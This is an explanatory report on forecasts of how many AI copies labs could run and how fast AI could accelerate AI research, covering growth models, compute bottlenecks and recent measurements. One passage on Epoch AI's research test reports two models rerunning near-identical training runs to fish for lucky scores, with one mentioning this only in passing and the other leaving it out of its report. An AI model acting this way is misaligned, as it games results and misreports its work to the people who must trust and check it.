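Steinhardt forecast in 2023 that the developer of a large language model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months, with a range of 0.4 million to 10 million years. This figure combines the number of copies with their speed. Steinhardt also estimates that each copy would work five times as fast as a person, so each would do one year of human work in 2.4 months, which implies 1.8 million copies.

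Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecasts perhaps 100 million human-equivalents by about 2027, using prices to convert chips into tokens. Tens of millions of chips at about $1 an hour, with tokens at GPT-4's price of $0.03 per thousand, would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. At 6,000 tokens per human-hour, that equals nearly 200 million people, and setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million. The calculation assumes that better algorithms will keep the cost of a token flat as models become more capable. Aschenbrenner adds that the researchers would soon run at more than ten times human speed, but the 100 million is based on total tokens and so already includes speed. Multiplying it by ten would count speed twice, unless the chips also produced ten times as many tokens.

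In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei estimates the number of AI copies and their speed separately. He predicts that the computing clusters expected by about 2027 will run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases the speed on a model taking a couple of seconds to read a page and perhaps 20 to write one. At 400 tokens a page, that writing speed is 20 tokens a second. This is much faster than a person writes, but only about 2.4 times the speed of thought that Epoch AI assumed.

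The AI 2027 scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model, which the scenario equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Four copies of the model therefore count as one of these sped-up coders.

The last column of the table combines copies and speed for all five forecasts.

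| Forecast | Published figure | Equivalent people working at once |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Several hundred million copies for a year | Several hundred million |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months | 9 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 100 million human-equivalents | 100 million |
| Amodei, 2024 | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Tens to hundreds of millions |
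| AI 2027, 2025 | 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed | 1.5 million |

The forecasts differ partly because they count different hardware. Aschenbrenner uses half of a fleet of tens of millions of chips, while AI 2027 assumes that one company devotes 6% of its computing power to running AI researchers. The AI 2027 figure also covers only coding, while the other forecasts assume broader abilities.

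### Forethought's growth model

A large workforce would speed up research, but progress might later slow as the easy discoveries ran out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether progress would instead keep accelerating without new hardware.

The forecast starts from full automation, when AI systems can substitute for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. These systems would choose research questions, design experiments, write the code and test the results. A system that could do everything except choose the questions wouldn't count as full automation.

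Forethought estimates that computers able to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies at ten words a second. Within a few years, the number would reach many millions. If each copy matched a top researcher, that many copies would far exceed the existing workforce. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do research on AI software, but most don't work on the most advanced models.

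However, the first systems might be much less efficient. If a copy had to think for thousands of seconds to do as much as an expert does in one, 10 million copies would equal only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects better algorithms to reduce the thinking time needed soon afterwards. It estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and its rough guess is that it would then double every month or two.

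The growth model relates software to all the research that people or AI systems have done so far:

**software level = constant × (cumulative research)^r**

The exponent r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. When growth is steady, it equals the rate at which software improves divided by the rate at which research effort grows. For software to double once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and so does the amount of new research that each successive doubling requires. But each doubling also doubles the AI workforce, so:

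**length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2**

If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Change in length from one doubling to the next | First five doublings, in days | Total for a 32-fold improvement |
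|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | None | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

Even the slowest case gives a 32-fold improvement in under a year. Forethought compares this to its rough estimate of how fast the best AI systems were already improving with the help of new hardware and higher spending. In the fastest case, the equation gives infinite progress in less than three months, so some physical limit would have to stop progress before then.

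The initial number of workers affects how long the first doubling takes, but not whether later doublings get shorter. That depends on whether r is above 1.

Forethought's central estimates of r from past research are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raises its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out most improvements in what AI can do and some methods that add to the gains from better training. But computing power was growing during that past research, which let researchers run more and larger experiments, so Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed.

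This range includes both acceleration and slowdown, and Forethought considers acceleration a serious possibility but is not confident in it. More efficient algorithms would reduce the compute that experiments need, which could partly replace new hardware. Training a new model can also take months, but Forethought argues that this would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, since developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten each training run.

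The forecasting model treats an improvement in ability as equivalent to a larger workforce. If a better AI system produces as much useful thinking as two copies of the old one, the model counts this as a doubling of software. This makes the equation simple, but the equivalence may not hold for an insight that no number of weaker researchers would have had.

### From copies to a multiplier in AI 2027

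AI 2027 builds its timeline around a superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do as much coding on its own as an AI company's coders could if each were as good as the company's best coder but worked 30 times as fast, and there were 30 times as many of them. Ignoring the difference in skill, that is equivalent to 900 coders for every coder the company employs.

The authors didn't assume that research would go 900 times as fast. They used a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves than it would with human researchers alone. Dean lists these values for 2027 alongside the number of copies and their speed:

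| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, all copies | Most advanced AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 69 million | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| Second | 400,000 | 116 million | Superhuman coder | 10 |
| Third | 500,000 | 180 million | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 258 million | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

Total output in tokens grows less than fourfold, while the multiplier grows 500-fold. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore comes from assuming that the AI systems get better at research, and a count of copies doesn't measure that improvement.

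The multiplier of 4 is low for such a large coding workforce because the scenario assumes that a shortage of computing for experiments slows the company down, and AI hasn't yet replaced its researchers' judgment. A team that spent three quarters of its time coding would get the same gain if coding became instantaneous.

The authors dated the later milestones by estimating how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then dividing by a multiplier that rises along the way. If people would need five years for one gap, and the multiplier rises from 10 to 50 by the same percentage for each unit of progress, the gap takes about three months. The authors forecast the multiplier at each milestone, so the three months depend on their judgment about research as well as on the amount of hardware.

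### What the AI Futures Model changed

In December 2025, the same group replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Under co-author Eli Lifland's median settings, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The largest part of the change, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps research before it reaches that level.

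The old model had overestimated that help in two ways. It assumed that if AI doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever, even as discoveries got harder to make. It also overestimated how much AI systems between those of 2025 and the superhuman coder would contribute, partly because of a programming error. Forecasting slower growth in computing and staff, counting the computing available for experiments, and changing other settings each added about another year.

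The new model's first milestone is an automated coder, which AI Futures Project defines as AI that would get as much coding done alone as all of a company's human coders would without AI. This is a much lower standard than the one for a superhuman coder, which requires 30 copies at 30 times the speed.

The second milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, also requires "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Lifland now estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment they choose as a median researcher does. If a company has enough computing power for 1,000 experiments a month, extra copies of an AI with median judgment soon have little to do, but giving the AI a top researcher's judgment could make the 1,000 experiments about four times as valuable.

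The AI Futures Project takes a different approach from Forethought, which measures better AI as a larger workforce. It considers the quality of research judgment a much more natural unit than the number of parallel workers. It therefore asks whether improvements in judgment alone could make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. They did so in 38% of its simulations, but in the median case each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

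The first version estimated when coding would be automated by extrapolating METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized this method because one setting, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the uplift was 2, and he expected the gain above 1 to double every five months until the uplift reached 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts an automated coder around May 2028. This forecast depends on how much faster engineers work, regardless of how many AI copies they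 use.

The starting value of 2 was a compromise between very different measurements. METR's trials suggested an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey.

### The forecast of November 2026

The latest forecast followed METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

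Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This is close to 2^0.8, the result of attributing 80% of a twofold acceleration to AI on a logarithmic scale. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

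Several of their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One extends the recent improvement in research taste, another extends the speed-ups that staff report, and a third extends the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. None of these starts from a number of copies. In the full model, the simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration give a median date of February 2027.

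Lifland and colleagues point out that speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires more than a 1.7-fold increase in labor. For example, if progress depended equally on labor and on computing for experiments, and computing stayed fixed, that speedup would require 2.9 times as much labor.

The forecast relies heavily on a single investigation with a wide margin of error. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect more complex work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

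METR's Ajeya Cotra, who didn't work on the investigation, finds that the acceleration meets Anthropic's own threshold for a dramatic speed-up. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year "naive" and says it depends on the acceleration compounding.

### Checking the forecasts in late 2026

Four of the five workforce forecasts have dates, none of which has arrived. Steinhardt's is for 2030, Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's are for about 2027, and AI 2027's first superhuman coder is due in March 2027. Karnofsky's has no date because it describes what would happen after someone builds a human-level AI. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this is unlikely.

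Some of the inputs to these forecasts can already be checked. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips could have run millions of copies of a large model at the end of 2025, though one company's training computers might not have been enough. Commercial models write faster than the 20 tokens a second that Amodei's example implies, but much more slowly than Dean forecast for early 2027.

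Use inside AI companies seems to be far below AI 2027's numbers. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees, its six agent-hours per hour worked would mean about 30,000 interactive agents running at any moment of the working day, many of them waiting for a reply. Dean forecasts 300,000 copies for a few months later. However, the Anthropic figure excludes any agents that run without supervision.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February, they found that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August the AI 2027 group gave a range of 70% to 90%. These averages include items such as benchmark scores and revenue, which can be on schedule even if AI does little research. A commentary on Second Thoughts noted that, by the group's own estimates, the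 speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted.

By November, Lifland and colleagues put the research speed-up from AI, previously the forecast's weak point, five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that reversal may be real progress, but they had also switched from their own estimates to METR's investigation of one company. At the low end of METR's range, the scenario would still be ahead of reality.

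The grades also apply to the scenario, not to each author's beliefs. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

The forecasts' central assumption, that a copy of an AI can replace a researcher, does not yet hold in general. In November 2026, none of the six models Epoch AI tested met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. A superhuman coder could still arrive by March, since coding is one of the things models do best. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether one exists, because they would have to compare a company's unreleased AI with its best engineers. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but still withheld most of the key evidence from the public.

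## How far would the forecasts move if the counts were wrong?

Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's digital workers ran from 400,000 to around 300 million, a 750-fold range. How much such an error matters to a forecast of AI research depends on how strongly extra researchers speed up progress. Suppose the pace rises with labor to the power 0.4:

**change in pace = (change in number of workers)^0.4**

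A tenfold error in the count then changes the pace 2.5 times, and the full 750-fold range changes it about 14 times. The exponent of 0.4 is only illustrative. It plays the part of λ in the growth models, for which published values run from 0.14 to 0.75, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Error in the count | Change in pace, exponent 0.14 | Exponent 0.4 | Exponent 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
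| 10-fold | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |
| 750-fold | 2.5 times | 14 times | 143 times |

Some forecasts instead use the count to estimate when there will be enough chips for a workforce of a given size. Li estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, tenfold growth takes about 1.5 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.6), so someone who overestimates the number of workers per chip tenfold will expect the workforce 1.5 years too early. A 750-fold error moves the date by 4.3 years. But the 4.6-fold figure covers only one year, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. If capacity grew only 2.6-fold a year, as raw computing power did, the same errors would move the date by 2.4 and 6.9 years.

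The delay is shorter for a research goal that the workforce reaches while it is still growing. Suppose a forecaster expects AI researchers to reach a goal in one year, during which their number grows 4.6-fold. If there are only a tenth as many, they start at 40% of the expected pace, but new chips increase that pace 1.8-fold a year, and they reach the goal after 1.9 years. However large the goal, the delay stays below 1.5 years, because after 1.5 years the actual workforce is as large as the one the forecaster assumed at the start.

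Other assumptions can matter more than the count. In the earlier table based on Forethought's growth model, a 32-fold improvement in software took 73 days with r at 3 and 300 days with r at 0.7, a fourfold difference. Having a tenth as many researchers, with an exponent of 0.4, would lengthen each period by a factor of only 2.5.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

These calculations treat labor as the only input, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The CES formula can combine the two inputs. For simplicity, this version gives them equal weight:

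**research effort = (0.5 × computing^ρ + 0.5 × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

Here computing means the chips available for experiments, and σ again measures how easily workers and computing can replace each other. Both inputs start at 1. In the table, the number of workers increases while computing stays at 1.

| σ | 10 times the workers | 1,000 times the workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
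| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/computing + 1/labor). As labor grows, 1/labor shrinks towards zero, but 1/computing stays at 1, so research effort can never more than double. A company that already had ten times its original labor would gain only 10% more research effort from another 750-fold increase, so the error that changed the pace by a factor of 14 in the first calculation would hardly matter here.

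### What AI companies' spending suggests

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies divide their research budgets. Using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, they looked at how the ratio of computing to staff changed with their relative price.

Their first version measured computing in operations, which became much cheaper over the period while wages changed little. If staff and computing were hard to substitute for each other, companies would have spent a growing share of their budgets on staff to keep labor from becoming the bottleneck. They didn't, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means labor can replace computing fairly easily.

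The second version measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive, because the models grew faster than the price of an operation fell. Companies spent a larger share of their budgets on computing, as they would if researchers couldn't do without such experiments. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is within the margin of error. If σ is zero, adding researchers is useless without more experiments.

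The two versions disagree because the price of computing falls in one and rises in the other. Whitfill and Wu preferred the second, but they didn't put much weight on it. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company had OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training computing in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warned that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they later wrote with seven other researchers, calls the findings inconclusive.

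One commenter calculated that the data implied about $30 million of research computing at OpenAI over 2023 and 2024, when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu answered that an undercount unrelated to prices wouldn't bias the estimate, though it should make people less sure of it. Another commenter pointed out that the data treated all labor as alike. Companies could hardly hire researchers who think ten times as fast, so their past spending can't show whether such researchers would need fewer experiments.

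The most important reply made the same point as Forethought, that better algorithms also reduce the compute experiments need, so the bottleneck may ease without new hardware. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this could happen, but said that a company that used the gain to train larger models would also make its experiments larger, and so could run only as many as before. It could run more only if it stopped enlarging its models for a while.

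### How would researchers cope with a tenth of the computing?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, started from a more direct question. Partly from poll answers, Greenblatt guessed that AI researchers with a tenth of their computing would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this suggests:

**pace of progress = constant × computing^0.4 × labor^0.6**

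The 0.4 here applies to computing, not to labor as in the first calculation. This formula corresponds to σ = 1, so there is no ceiling, and a tenfold error in the number of workers changes the pace fourfold.

Greenblatt wanted to know whether AI researchers could make software progress accelerate without new hardware. A reply corrected Greenblatt's arithmetic and gave this test, in which progress accelerates if the result is above 1:

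**0.6 × growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs**

Greenblatt estimated that computing had grown fourfold a year and labor 1.6-fold, after allowing for duplicated work. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, a calculation using the logarithms of these growth factors gives 0.90, just short of acceleration. If efficiency grows fourfold a year, the result is 0.99.

Small changes to the guesses matter. If researchers with a tenth of the computing would work 3 times slower instead of 2.5 times, the 0.90 falls to 0.72. After another reply, Greenblatt came to think that doubling algorithmic efficiency might quadruple the work AI researchers can do, since better algorithms also make them more capable. That would raise the 0.90 to 1.8. None of these changes involves the starting number of workers.

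### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

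A worker count based on lines of code would credit AI with most of the company's programming, even though progress hadn't sped up. Experiments may have been the bottleneck. A simpler possibility is that the AI saved people less time than its share of the code suggests, since about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The following month, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the help had only just begun to matter or had sped up releases without making the models improve faster. An executive's remark is also weaker evidence than an index, though outsiders can't check the index either.

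Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

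Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That doesn't rule out a shortage of computing for experiments if Anthropic was buying more of it at the same time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more, because researchers can make use of more experiments when AI makes them more productive. Using Greenblatt's newer exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, while METR tentatively attributes 80%.

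The two shares measure slightly different things. If a company buys more chips because of AI's help, the chips' contribution is partly an effect of AI. But a forecast of what AI researchers could do without new hardware has to exclude that contribution, and by Tadepalli's estimate those researchers would then add much less.

### Can more copies make up for poor judgment?

A forecast can also go wrong by treating ability as if it were a larger number of workers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI can do only a certain share of research tasks, and people have to do the rest. However much AI labor is available, research can't exceed this multiple of what people would do alone:

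**highest multiple = (1 ÷ share of tasks AI can't do)^(1/(1 − σ))**

The paper sets σ, a measure of how well one research task can replace another, at 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited copies of it would increase research only 5.9-fold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. More copies still help while research is well below the limit, but near it, further gains require AI that can do more of the tasks.

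Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project alone by giving 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

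GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method also slowed training. After adjusting for that and excluding gains outside the task's scope, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report. The best of 100 runs of a useless method typically scores 2.5 standard deviations above the method's average, so more copies of the models could have produced more impressive false results for people to check.

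Lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still couldn't match its results. Epoch AI tried only one research problem, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents fell short. Owen and Bye say the models in their own test did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

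Many small improvements can sometimes add up to a large one. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon, a training method that people developed for the contest, cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Recent improvements that contestants found with AI's help saved about 1% each. Matching Muon would take 23 such improvements. A large group of agents might find them, if that many exist and they still work when combined.

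### Measuring judgment separately

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model under test proposes an experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 always writes and runs the code, and the model under test then reads the results and decides what to try next. Each of the eight AI research tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the paper compares the models with the best expert attempt.

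Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), where a ratio of 2 means reaching the same result in half the computing time. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

What the 2.3 is worth depends on whether experiments are the bottleneck, assuming that better choices have the same effect as more chips:

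- With σ at 0.5 in the two-input formula and labor already at 1,000 times its starting level, choosing experiments 2.3 times as well raises research effort 2.3-fold. Adding ten times more workers raises it by less than 0.1%.
- With Greenblatt's original exponents, choosing experiments 2.3 times as well has the same effect as having 1.7 times as many workers.

The model's contribution looks very different when measured by cost. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and one with an expert cost $9,123, so the money spent on one expert run would cover 32 model runs. Counting those runs as 32 researchers would not measure how well they used the chips.

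Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking could replace some experiments. They made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the running experiment finished first. The model used computing 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost was 53% higher. The interval around the 1.38 estimate ran from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, so the true effect may be zero. If the effect is real, labor can replace some computing, though this test doesn't show how much.

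The quality of models' final results, regardless of the computing used, is improving more slowly than their efficiency. It has doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something new.

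The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at telling a real gain from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real, which may help explain why Epoch AI's staff had to check every result in their own test.

All eight tasks come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. In versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring method, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also gives models the problem to solve. Anthropic tested how well models choose problems by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with the test's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers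 and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 points either way.

### What better judgment does to the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn found that research taste, as measured by TasteVal, has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the AI Futures Model assume a doubling every 8 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn changed only that assumption to match their result, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%.

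The date moved by 1.6 years, slightly more than a tenfold error in the count would move the date when a workforce of a given size is reached. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes that models will improve at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments, and that the trend on small tasks holds for the largest training runs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a test that doesn't start from a number of copies. It estimates that raising a model's score by one point on the same index takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. AI progress can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, the paper estimates a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and it notes that this figure has been rising.

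That 9% leaves out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that each additional point of taste makes computing for experiments go about 15% further. If AI ran the whole laboratory, adding this effect would make acceleration self-sustaining over most of the paper's plausible range.

The result changes if people still do part of the work. If a third of the research budget goes to human researchers, acceleration sustains itself only under the more optimistic half of the paper's assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries, according to The Information. If a company still divided its budget that way, acceleration would not sustain itself, regardless of how many AI copies its chips could run.
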